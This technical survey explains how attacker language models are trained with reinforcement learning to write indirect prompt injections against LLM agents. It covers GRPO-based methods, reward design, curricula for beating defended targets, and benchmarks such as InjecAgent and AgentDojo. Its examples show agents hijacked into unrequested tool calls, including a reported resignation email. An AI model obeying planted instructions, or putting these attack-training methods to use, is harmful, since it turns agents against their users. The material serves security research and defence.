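# Reinforcement learning for attacks on LLM agents: learning from delayed outcomes and reusing past attacks

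## How an attacker model is trained against an agent

An LLM agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools to read email, search the web, edit files or run code. Much of what these tools return comes from strangers, who can put instructions in it. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. The injection is indirect when it is in content the agent reads, such as a web page, rather than in the user's own message. People wrote most of the early attacks by hand, but several research groups now use reinforcement learning to train a second language model, the attacker, to write them. The attacker makes many attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of these groups want to find an agent's weaknesses before somebody else does.

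### From planted text to wrong action

In an invented, harmless example, Mara belongs to a book club, and her agent can read the club's shared notes and edit her calendar. Another member, who can write in the notes but has no access to her calendar, adds a paragraph asking any assistant that reads it to put "bring biscuits" in the calendar for Friday. The paragraph has no effect until Wednesday, when Mara asks her agent to summarise the notes. The agent calls the notes tool, and the tool return (what a tool sends back after a call) contains the real notes and the added paragraph. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls the calendar tool with the right day and words, creating an entry Mara never asked for, whether or not she also gets her summary. It fails if the agent only writes the summary.

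The weakness arises because the system's instructions, the user's request and the tool returns all reach the model as one long sequence of tokens (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). Only special markers distinguish the parts, and the model processes a sentence in the notes by the same mechanism as a sentence from Mara.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that a trained attacker found against the company's own browser agent. The attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

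### The training loop

Suppose researchers want to know how often a planted paragraph can fool an agent like Mara's. They set up a loop:

1. The attacker gets a goal, here the biscuit entry, with whatever context the rules allow, such as Mara's request.
2. The attacker writes a candidate attack.
3. The test software puts the attack into the notes and runs the target, meaning the agent under attack.
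4. A checker looks at what the target did and returns a score, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights so that high-scoring attacks become more likely, and the loop starts again.

Steps 1 to 4 make up one episode. The score is an outcome reward because it comes only at the end of the episode. Only step 5 changes the attacker's policy, which is how the attacker chooses what to write.

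The size of the loop varies widely. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes rounds with 4 goals and 12 attacks per goal, so the attacker changes only after 48 episodes. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker, RL-Hammer, from a small open model with 8 billion parameters, using 310 training cases, 8 attempts per goal, and a single server. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's attacker roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model, and trained the targets alongside it. They also added a validity check between steps 2 and 3 that gives a score of 0 to any attack that breaks the rules of the exercise, even if it worked.

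*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) models the same problem as a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning. The state is the goal, the context and the tokens written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The reward is zero until the text is complete and the target has run. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected reward.

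Attackers use reinforcement learning because an outsider cannot see a commercial model's weights, and so cannot use the target's gradients to improve the text of an attack. Older methods for jailbreaking (getting a model to produce content its developer has forbidden) get round the all-or-nothing score by raising the probability that the model's answer opens with an agreeable phrase. Chen and colleagues argue that this substitute suits prompt injection badly. An agent may be willing to comply and still call the wrong tool or pass the wrong arguments, and the attack succeeds only if the agent makes one specific call with the right arguments.

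Everything the attacker learns depends on the checker, so its design matters. Wen and colleagues parse the target's output and test whether it contains the intended call with the correct parameters. Other setups inspect the calendar, inbox or bank account afterwards. A third option is to have another language model judge the result. This is easy to extend to new tasks, but an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*. An attacker trained with such a judge could then earn reward for attacks that never worked on the agent.

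### What the attacker may see and change

A threat model defines what the attacker can do. Most work on trained attackers uses one of three, and success rates measured under different threat models are hard to compare.

The most common lets the attacker control one piece of untrusted content. Wallace and colleagues allow a single tool response, or a small set of files that carry no special authority. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives as examples part of a local file, a banner on a web page and the body of an email. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the original content it will alter. It may also query the target a limited number of times, and sometimes it gets back the target's complete run and the probabilities the target gave to its tokens. That is generous. Chen and colleagues assume less: the attacker can query the agent and can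 tell whether the injected action happened. (One version of their method also uses a signal for whether the user's own task got done, which they concede is realistic mainly in a test environment that the attacker controls.)

In a second threat model, the attacker sits between an agent and its tools. *Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack on systems in which several agents work together. The attacker sees every tool call that one of the agents makes and can replace the result, but at most three times in the whole run, so it has to choose when to intervene. It never sees the agents' messages to each other or their internal states. Its only goal is to make the joint task fail, for example through a wrong answer or code that won't compile, whereas the biscuit attack makes an agent do something extra.

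The third setup is a conversation. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker and the defending model alternate for a fixed number of turns. Unlike an attack that relies on a paragraph planted in advance, this lets the attacker read each reply before writing its next message and change its approach partway through.

Hofer and colleagues draw two more distinctions, which apply to all of the above. A white-box attacker has the target's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A single-task attacker knows exactly what the user will ask, while a task-universal attacker must write a single injection that works across many requests. The member of Mara's book club is a black-box attacker, and unless he can guess that she will ask for a summary, he needs something close to a task-universal attack.

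Some attackers also keep an attack memory, a searchable store of their own past attempts. This is different from poisoning a target's memory, which *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) lists as one of the paths into an agent.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of these projects do step 5 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which was introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems. The usual method before it, PPO, trains a second large model to predict the reward and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task, so it doesn't need the second model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an attempt therefore counts as good or bad only relative to the others made on the same prompt.

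For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the attacker writes eight versions of the biscuit paragraph and one of them works. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The successful version gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the one success carries as much weight as the seven failures together. (These figures use the population standard deviation, as *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) does. Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives +2.47 and −0.35.) GRPO pushes harder towards a success when successes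 are rarer. With four successes in eight, each success would get +1 and each failure −1.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. In practice, a small constant in the denominator keeps the division defined, so every advantage is exactly zero and the attacker gets no learning signal. The same happens if all eight succeed, but then the attacker has little left to learn.

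The advantages then enter the objective that training maximises. Each token $t$ of attempt $i$ contributes a clip term:

$$C_{i,t} = \min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

The objective averages these terms over the tokens of each attempt, then over the attempts in the group, and subtracts a KL term:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{mean}_{i}\,\operatorname{mean}_{t}\, C_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

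The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Raising the ratio raises the objective when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, so training makes the tokens of a successful attack more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

The clip term limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, for instance, there is no further gain from raising the probability of a token in a successful attack above 1.2 times its old value, or from lowering the probability of a token in a failed attack below 0.8 times its old value.

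The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the attacker has drifted from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model it started as. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift. In ordinary training, the penalty keeps a model fluent and generally useful. An attacker needs this less, and Wen and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero. When every attack in a group fails, the KL term is also the only part of the objective still active, so the update can only pull the attacker back towards the reference model.

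### Three separate difficulties

**Successes are rare.** An attacker whose attempts work one time in a hundred has only about an 8% chance of seeing a success in a group of eight, so it learns nothing from more than nine groups in ten. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO reached an attack success rate (ASR, the share of test cases in which the attack works) of about 60% against an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but stayed near zero against commercial-scale or specially defended models even after long training. Yin and colleagues found that plain GRPO averaged 5% per attempt over 13 benchmarks against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. Both teams responded by changing the training, either adding an easier target or giving the few successes more weight.

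**The result comes many steps late.** In the version of GRPO that scores only the outcome, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token of an attempt. This is crude but tolerable when the attack is one short paragraph in some meeting notes. The attacker of Yan and colleagues, however, has to decide each turn which past attacks to look up, whether to attack now and what to change, and it is scored only at the end, on whether the system failed. A winning run may contain two pointless interventions, and GRPO rewards them as much as the one that mattered. *MJ* (2026) observes that in conversations some turns make visible progress while others only prepare context that helps several turns later, so a low score for a preparatory turn would be misleading. Working out which earlier decisions deserve credit for a later result is called credit assignment. A higher success rate does not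 solve it, because GRPO can credit the wrong steps even in a group with four wins and four losses, which provides plenty of signal.

**An attacker trained against one model may not work against others**, even if its successes in training were frequent and its episodes short. Wen and colleagues' attacker trained only against the small Llama model succeeded in 100% of test cases on that model and in 0% against GPT-4o and GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues found the same barrier using search methods instead of reinforcement learning. The injections they optimised on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. Attacks transfer better between some other pairs of models, but training reward alone is a poor guide to how an attacker will do against a target it wasn't trained on.

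### Why InjecAgent is easier to attack than AgentDojo

Two benchmarks turn up in much of this research, and the same attacker can look nearly unbeatable on one and mediocre on the other.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 test cases. Each test assumes that the agent has already called the right tool and has just received the poisoned result. For the 30 attacker instructions that do direct harm, such as unlocking a door, the evaluation checks only the agent's next action. The other 32 steal data and need two steps, fetching the data and sending it off. Even these depend mostly on the first step. GPT-4 took that step in about 33% of valid runs, and when it did, it took the second 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues note that the agent has only two tools, the one the user needed and the one the attacker wants.

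AgentDojo places the agent in a working environment with an inbox, a calendar, a bank account or a travel site. Debenedetti and colleagues built 97 user tasks and 629 security tests for the first version. Some user tasks need up to 18 chained tool calls, some attacker goals need up to 20 steps, and the workspace environment alone offers 24 tools. For an attack to succeed, the agent has to reach the poisoned content on its own, pick the right tool for the attacker's purpose and fill in valid arguments, all while working on the user's task. The checker compares the state of the environment with the attacker's goal, regardless of what the agent says it did, and counts partial completion as failure. One goal asked the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the attack's success rate was 0%.

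The gap in results is large. RL-Hammer and PISmith each trained an attacker on each benchmark, and the table gives success per single attempt.

| Attacker | Target | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer (Wen and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 98% | 51% |
| RL-Hammer (Wen and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 26% |
| PISmith (Yin and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 62% |
| PISmith (Yin and colleagues) | GPT-5-nano | 95% | 24% |

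Resistance to attack explains only part of that gap. Wen and colleagues also gave the agents the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, and GPT-4o completed 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. The attacker's success rate was about four fifths of that ceiling for GPT-4o and about two thirds for Claude. Much of the apparent safety of these older models on AgentDojo came from their inability to complete the tasks, and it should shrink as agents become more capable.

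Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano completed 80% of AgentDojo's user tasks when it was not under attack, compared with 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a general lack of skill is a poor explanation for the 24%. The attacker's training may be part of the reason. Yin and colleagues trained their AgentDojo attacker only on workspace tasks but also tested it on banking, travel and Slack tasks, so the figure reflects both the difficulty of full workflows and the difficulty of applying what the attacker learned to new tasks.

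## Learning when almost every attack fails

A GRPO group teaches the attacker something only if it contains both a success and a failure. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call such a group informative. If each attempt on a task succeeds with probability $s$, a group of $K$ attempts is informative with probability

$$\Lambda_K = 1 - (1-s)^K - s^K$$

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every attempt fails and the chance that every attempt succeeds. For $K = 8$, the formula gives the 8% mentioned earlier when $s = 0.01$, and 0.8% when $s = 0.001$. Wen and colleagues' attacker, RL-Hammer, makes eight attempts on each of eight goals before an update. At a success rate of 1%, about half of these batches of 64 attempts would contain no successes.

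Larger groups help only slowly. At a 1% success rate, the attacker would need 69 attempts per task for an even chance of at least one success. Informative groups are even rarer when successes are concentrated in a few tasks. If attacks succeeded half the time on one task in fifty and never on the other forty-nine, the average success rate would still be 1%, but only about 2% of groups of eight would be informative.

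Yin and colleagues compared plain GRPO with RL-Hammer and their own method, PISmith, on InjecAgent. All three started from the same attacker model. The figures are attack success rates with a single attempt (ASR@1).

| Target | Plain GRPO | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 61% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-5-nano | 11% | 86% | 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 6% | 98% | 99% |

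Plain GRPO is usable against the first two targets but stalls on the last two. Wen and colleagues saw the same difference between an undefended Llama model and Meta-SecAlign-8B.

In mathematics training, one standard fix is to discard uninformative groups and sample others, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does. Yin and colleagues point out that against a strong defence, this would discard nearly the whole batch. Mathematics training can also use easier problems, but in prompt injection the target largely determines the difficulty.

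### RL-Hammer: add an easier target

Wen and colleagues found their main remedy when they trained an attacker against the easy Llama model alone and saw that, midway through, some of its attacks also worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B. Training on the easy model first and switching later did not make use of this transfer, because by then the attacker had specialised in the easy model. When they moved such an attacker to a stronger model like GPT-4o, it earned almost no reward, even with further training.

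They therefore run every attack against both models from the start and give partial credit:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the attack works on both targets} \\ \alpha & \text{if it works only on the hard one} \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if it works only on the easy one} \\ 0 & \text{if it works on neither} \end{cases}$$

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on defending agents, uses RL-Hammer as a test and weights the hard and easy targets 3 to 1, so $\alpha$ is 0.75. Suppose that of eight biscuit paragraphs, five fail on both models, two work only on the easy one and one works on both. The rewards are five 0s, two 0.25s and a 1. The advantages are about −0.58 for the failures, +0.19 for the two partial successes and +2.50 for the full one, so the attacker moves mostly towards the attack that beat the hard target.

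Early in training, no attack succeeds on the hard target, so the rewards in a group are only 0 and 0.25. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the 0.25, so training reinforces easy-target successes exactly as strongly as if they were worth 1, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Until the first success on the hard target, joint training is therefore equivalent to training on the easy target alone, and it helps only if something the attacker learns there happens to work on both.

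In Wen and colleagues' ablation, an attacker trained only on the robust model earned a reward close to zero throughout. When the attacker trained on both an easy model and the robust one, its reward rose first on the easy model and then on the robust one. Training with an all-or-nothing reward instead of partial credit was much slower and produced a weaker attacker.

The second remedy is to drop the KL term. Wen and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. Larger values gave lower rewards, and even 0.01 left the attacker at a clearly worse level than zero, which brought it close to a perfect reward. Dropping the term also saves memory, since there is no reference model to run. (These ablations compare rewards during training, not success on held-out cases.)

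Without a constraint, the attacker sometimes drifted into very long, repetitive output. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues give the reward only if the attack works and the attacker has put it between the required markers. They also tried a separate small reward for correct formatting, but the attacker learned to format its output and neglected to attack. Any method that supplements a sparse reward carries this risk, because the attacker can learn to earn the extra reward for something easy and neglect the behavior it was meant to support.

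The full recipe reached attack success rates of 98% on Meta-SecAlign-8B and 92% on GPT-5-mini in InjecAgent. For GPT-5, the attacker trained on GPT-5-mini as well as the easy Llama model and reached 72%. Others have reused the recipe largely unchanged. *Heads of Security* (2026), another paper on defences, also uses an easier second target, a KL coefficient of zero and eight attempts per goal.

### PISmith: keep exploring, and make successes count

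PISmith trains against the defended target alone. Yin and colleagues trace plain GRPO's failure there to two problems.

One is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely the attacker spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. When the attacker has only a handful of successes to learn from, GRPO reinforces the particular wording of those few. The next attempts look more alike, so they are less likely to turn up a different attack that works, and what the attacker does learn comes from an ever narrower range. Eventually it writes near-copies of one text, all the rewards in a group agree, and learning stops. (Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, also traces narrowing to a success-only reward acting through the group-relative advantage.)

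The KL term might seem to guard against this, because it contains the entropy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Reducing the divergence does raise $H(\pi)$, but the cross-entropy term also pulls the attacker back towards a general-purpose model that hasn't been trained to produce effective attacks. RL-Hammer discards both terms, while PISmith discards only the cross-entropy.

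The other problem is that failures dilute the signal from successes, which point to actual weaknesses. With one success in eight attempts, half of the total push comes from the seven failures, even though each failure shows only that one of countless possible wordings did not work.

Both remedies depend on the mean reward $\bar r$, which with 0/1 rewards is the share of attempts that succeed. The formulas are easier to read with a scarcity factor $u$, which is 1 when nothing works and falls to 0 once $\bar r$ reaches a threshold $\tau$:

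$$u = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau}\right)$$

The first remedy adds an entropy term to the loss that training minimises:

$$L_{\text{entropy}} = \begin{cases} -\beta H & \text{if } H < H_{\text{cap}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \beta = \beta_{\text{base}} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\text{base}})\,u$$

The attacker gets a bonus for variety, which is largest when successful attacks are rarest. A cap limits the bonus because the advantages are so weak early in training that the bonus would otherwise dominate, flatten the token probabilities and turn the output into nonsense. Yin and colleagues set the cap at 0.5 and let $\beta$ range from 0.001 to 0.01.

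The second remedy multiplies the advantage of successful attempts only:

$$\tilde A_i = \begin{cases} \gamma A_i & \text{if attempt } i \text{ succeeds} \\ A_i & \text{if it fails} \end{cases} \qquad \gamma = 1 + (\gamma_{\max} - 1)\,u$$

With the paper's threshold of 0.5 and maximum factor of 5, one success in eight gives

$$u = \frac{0.5 - 0.125}{0.5} = 0.75, \qquad \gamma = 1 + 4 \times 0.75 = 4$$

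The successful paragraph's advantage rises from +2.65 to about +10.6, while the failures' advantages still add up to −2.65. When four or more of the eight succeed, $u$ is zero and the factor is 1, so the advantages are the same as in plain GRPO.

Yin and colleagues tested PISmith's entropy term and success weighting separately on the 13 benchmarks where plain GRPO averaged an ASR@1 of 0.05 against Meta-SecAlign-8B. PISmith reached 0.09 without the entropy term, 0.57 without the success weighting, and 0.87 with both. The weighting therefore added 0.30 with the entropy term, which keeps the attacker exploring, but only 0.04 without it. This fits the diagnosis, because the weighting can only amplify successes that the attacker has already found. The 0.04 comes from a less clean comparison, because the plain GRPO run also kept the KL penalty that PISmith drops. The 13 benchmarks consist of question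 answering, retrieval and long-document tasks, none of which requires a tool call, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether attacks succeeded.

In the same test, RL-Hammer averaged 0.48. Its worst result was on a long-document version of the question-answering set HotpotQA, where the user demands only the answer. RL-Hammer scored 0.01 there, and PISmith scored 0.61. Yin and colleagues suspect that training jointly against an undefended model and a strongly defended one produces mismatched training signals, which would teach the attacker things that help only against the undefended model.

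### AutoInject: rank the failures

When every attempt in a group fails, some may still have come closer than others. Chen and colleagues built AutoInject to learn from that difference. Throughout training the software keeps the best text found so far, $x^*$. It shows each new attempt $x$ to a feedback model (usually GPT-4o-mini) alongside $x^*$, together with the attacker's goal and the user's task. The feedback model reasons about which text is more likely to succeed and then answers 1 if it is the new one and 0 if not. The software reads off the probabilities of those two answers and normalises them to get a preference score

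$$r^{\text{pref}} = P(x \succ x^*)$$

which lies between 0 and 1 and exists even if neither text has ever worked. The total reward is

$$R = 0.7\, r^{\text{sec}} + 0.3\, r^{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r^{\text{pref}}$$

where $r^{\text{sec}}$ records whether the attack worked and $r^{\text{util}}$ whether the user's own task got done. The second of these is optional. The weight $\gamma$ (unrelated to PISmith's) falls as the attacker uses up its budget of queries: 0.8 for the first tenth, then 0.5 until 30%, 0.3 until half, and 0.1 after that.

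Suppose eight early biscuit paragraphs all fail and Mara gets her summary every time. Plain GRPO then gives all eight the same reward and learns nothing from them. AutoInject might give one paragraph a preference score of 0.7 and another 0.4. Their rewards are then 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.86 and 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.62, so the attacker moves towards the first.

The preference score has a large weight early in training. At $\gamma = 0.8$, a failed attack that leaves the user's task intact gets a higher reward than a successful one that ruins it if the failed attack's preference score is more than 0.5 higher. The lower weight used later prevents this. But in a group where every attack fails and the user's task always gets done, the weight has no effect at any stage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. This division also magnifies small differences, so preference scores spread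 from 0.49 to 0.51 can produce updates to the attacker as large as those from scores spread from 0.1 to 0.9.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* describes a remedy for that last problem in a system that also trains on graded scores. The trainer adds 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing, so a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 gets advantages a sixth of the size they would otherwise have. The trainer also drops groups with a standard deviation below 0.001. The paper also reports cases in which its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, credited attacks with breaking a policy they had not broken. AutoInject is partly protected from this kind of error because AgentDojo's own check of the environment decides whether an attack worked, although errors by the feedback model can still distort the training.

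AutoInject also differs from RL-Hammer and PISmith in training a separate small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for each pair of user task and attacker goal, rather than one attacker for many tasks. The model writes at most 30 tokens, which AutoInject appends to a fixed, hand-written attack. Training stops when an attack works without disturbing the user's task, or after 260 queries. AutoInject's success rates therefore show how often a search on each test case finds a working attack, and are not comparable with the single-attempt rates of the other two methods.

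Chen and colleagues removed the parts in turn on AgentDojo's 144 banking cases.

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano (easier) | GPT-5-nano (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.69% | 36.57% |
| No feedback model | 95.14% | 25.00% |
| No GRPO training | 88.32% | 19.44% |
| Neither | 90.51% | 17.36% |

On the easier target, the untrained model already finds an attack in nine out of ten cases, and the feedback adds little. On GPT-5-nano, the feedback adds about 12 points with training and 2 without it. So the feedback helps mainly by giving GRPO a training signal, and only slightly by picking out the better texts.

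Over all 949 AgentDojo cases, AutoInject succeeded in 58% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 24% and 2% for the best hand-written template against each model. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, it was tested on 32 cases chosen to be the hardest and succeeded in 7 (22%).

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the reward alone explains these results by giving the same reward and number of queries to a simple search that replaces 30% of the best text's tokens at random and keeps any improvement. This search reached 34% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. An evolutionary search in which language models propose and criticise attacks did about as well as AutoInject on two small open models, but it reached only 14% on GPT-5-nano's banking cases, compared with AutoInject's 37%, so learning seems to matter most where successes are rare.

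AutoInject learns against the commercial models with a KL coefficient of 1.0, a hundred times the value that hindered RL-Hammer. The difference in training length may explain this. AutoInject trains on at most about 32 groups per case, so it has little time to drift far from its starting point, whereas RL-Hammer trains for more than a thousand steps and benefits from the longer training.

The attacker in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses its best attempt more directly. After the first try on a case, the software puts the best text so far into the attacker's prompt and encourages the attacker to beat it.

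### When there is no success to learn from

PISmith can amplify a success only after the attacker has found one. If every attempt in a group fails, $\gamma$ is at its maximum of 5 but has no effect, because it multiplies an advantage of zero. The entropy term still changes the attacker, but no successful attack guides those changes. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained PISmith and RL-Hammer attackers against two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. They used part of AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases. Both methods scored 0% on both models, even with ten attempts per case.

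One solution is to train a PISmith attacker on a curriculum of targets, starting with a model it can sometimes beat and moving on to harder ones. RL-Hammer also relies on an easier model, but a very weak one, and this choice matters a great deal. ASR@10 counts a case as a success if any of ten attempts works.

| Sequence of targets | Tested on | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
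| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Before each stage, they freeze the attacker and test whether it ever succeeds against the next target. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano made 1,800 attempts on Terra, ten on each of 180 training cases, and failed every time. Its chance of success may not have been zero, but it was too small to learn from on this budget. After the Luna stage, the attacker succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. The roughly 34 successes came from 11 of the 180 cases, so more than 90% of the groups of ten attempts would still have contained only failures and taught it nothing. The remaining groups were enough for PISmith to reach a 45% success rate.

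The attacker earns plenty of reward against an easy target like GPT-4o-mini, but what it learns there is almost useless against Luna. A useful intermediate target is one that the attacker can already beat occasionally and is robust enough that the next target won't simply block what the attacker learns.

### What the remedies cost and assume

All of these methods treat the target as a black box, but they differ in how often they query it and in what else they need.

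| Method | Attacks sent to the target | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 99,200 on InjecAgent | An easy model that can run the same tasks |
| PISmith | 15,000 for question answering, 44,800 for AgentDojo | At least a few successes early on |
| AutoInject | Up to 260 per test case | A feedback model that can judge failed attacks |
| Target curriculum | One PISmith run per stage | A series of targets of rising difficulty |

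RL-Hammer's total comes from 310 goals, 8 attempts per goal and 40 passes through the data. Each attack also goes to the easy model, which doubles the number of model runs. In their own comparison, Yin and colleagues count 30,000 training queries for RL-Hammer and 15,000 for PISmith, but half of RL-Hammer's go to a small, undefended model that takes little compute to run. Wen and colleagues call the number of queries their method's main limitation, partly because a provider may notice the traffic and ban the account.

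AutoInject needs fewer queries than this for a single goal, but it trains from scratch for each case, so covering all 949 AgentDojo cases could take up to 246,740 queries. A case that reaches its query limit takes about an hour and a half on one graphics card, mostly spent waiting for the target to respond. RL-Hammer and PISmith train once and can then write attacks for new cases with little additional work.

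Budgets also affect how the methods rank. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark with its own attack method, first gave RL-Hammer and PISmith the same number of attempts as that method, then trained both on their published schedules. Both did better against nearly every defence on the published schedules, and PISmith improved substantially, but AutoDojo's attack remained the strongest against eight of the defences.

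Chen and colleagues object that RL-Hammer's reliance on an easy model is a strong assumption, since an attacker rarely has access to the system in which the target runs. A company testing its own agent can run any model it likes in a copy of the environment, but an outsider would first have to build an imitation of the tools and data. AutoInject doesn't need an easy model, but it has to query the real target repeatedly on the exact case being attacked and find out each time whether the action happened. PISmith needs only the record of successes and failures, but it is useless when there are no successes.

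In most of the experiments described here, the attacker writes one text, the target runs, and the attacker receives a score. The methods make scores above zero more frequent or more influential, or use a graded score instead. They do little to address delayed outcomes because there is only one decision to credit. In a run with several interventions, PISmith's weighting would amplify the credit for the useless ones as well as the useful ones.

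## Passing the final result back to earlier steps

An attacker that can intervene several times has to work out which interventions caused the damage. Evo-Attacker, which Yan and colleagues built to sabotage teams of agents, can alter up to three tool returns per run, but it gets feedback only at the end, on whether the team's task failed.

Suppose three agents plan an outing for Mara's book club. One of them looks up the weather, then the train times, then the museum's phone number. The attacker controls the results of these lookups, perhaps through a hijacked connection or a compromised outside service, and knows the task and how the team is organised. The attack succeeds if the finished plan doesn't work.

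### Retrieve, reflect, modify

Each time the agent calls its tools, the attacker goes through up to three stages.

1. It writes a search query based on the task, the current calls and the history so far. The query returns the five most similar entries in its attack memory.
2. It reflects on whether those past attacks fit the present situation, then chooses to attack, look further or hold back.
3. If it attacks, it picks one of the tool calls and writes an instruction for changing the result. A separate modifier carries out the instruction, and the agent receives the altered result.

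If the attacker chooses to look further, it returns to the first stage with a refined query. The original result goes through unchanged if the attacker hasn't decided to attack after a fixed number of rounds. Holding back saves an alteration for later, which suits results that matter little to the task or whose format is so strict that a change would probably fail. In the example, a good attacker would leave the weather result unchanged and wait for the train times.

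A run with ten rounds of tool calls includes at least twenty decisions (ten queries and ten reflections), plus any alterations. Yan and colleagues found that the attack did more damage when they raised the limit on alterations from one to five, especially in long research tasks, where one alteration is often not enough. More rounds of reflection also helped, though each extra round helped less. Both changes add decisions that have to be evaluated from the same final result.

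### One advantage for every step

Yan and colleagues call their training method Attack-Flow GRPO. The reward for episode $i$ is

$$R_i = F_i + \lambda S_i$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if the team's task failed and 0 otherwise, and $S_i$ penalises badly formed output and attempts to exceed the limit of three. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. The attacker runs eight episodes on the same task, and the training software turns their rewards into one advantage $A_i$ per episode, as in ordinary GRPO.

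Every token the attacker wrote in episode $i$ then gets this same $A_i$, whether it belongs to a query, a reflection or an alteration. Researchers call this broadcasting. The objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{mean}_{i}\left(\frac{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}_i} C_{i,t}}{L_i}\right) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

Here the mean is over the eight episodes, $L_i$ is the length of episode $i$, and $C_{i,t}$ is the clip term defined earlier. The set $\mathcal{I}_i$ contains only the tokens that the attacker wrote. The record of an episode also contains tool returns and text from the target, which the training software masks out of the loss. Without this mask, training would adjust the attacker's probabilities for text it did not write, and a successful episode would teach it to imitate that text.

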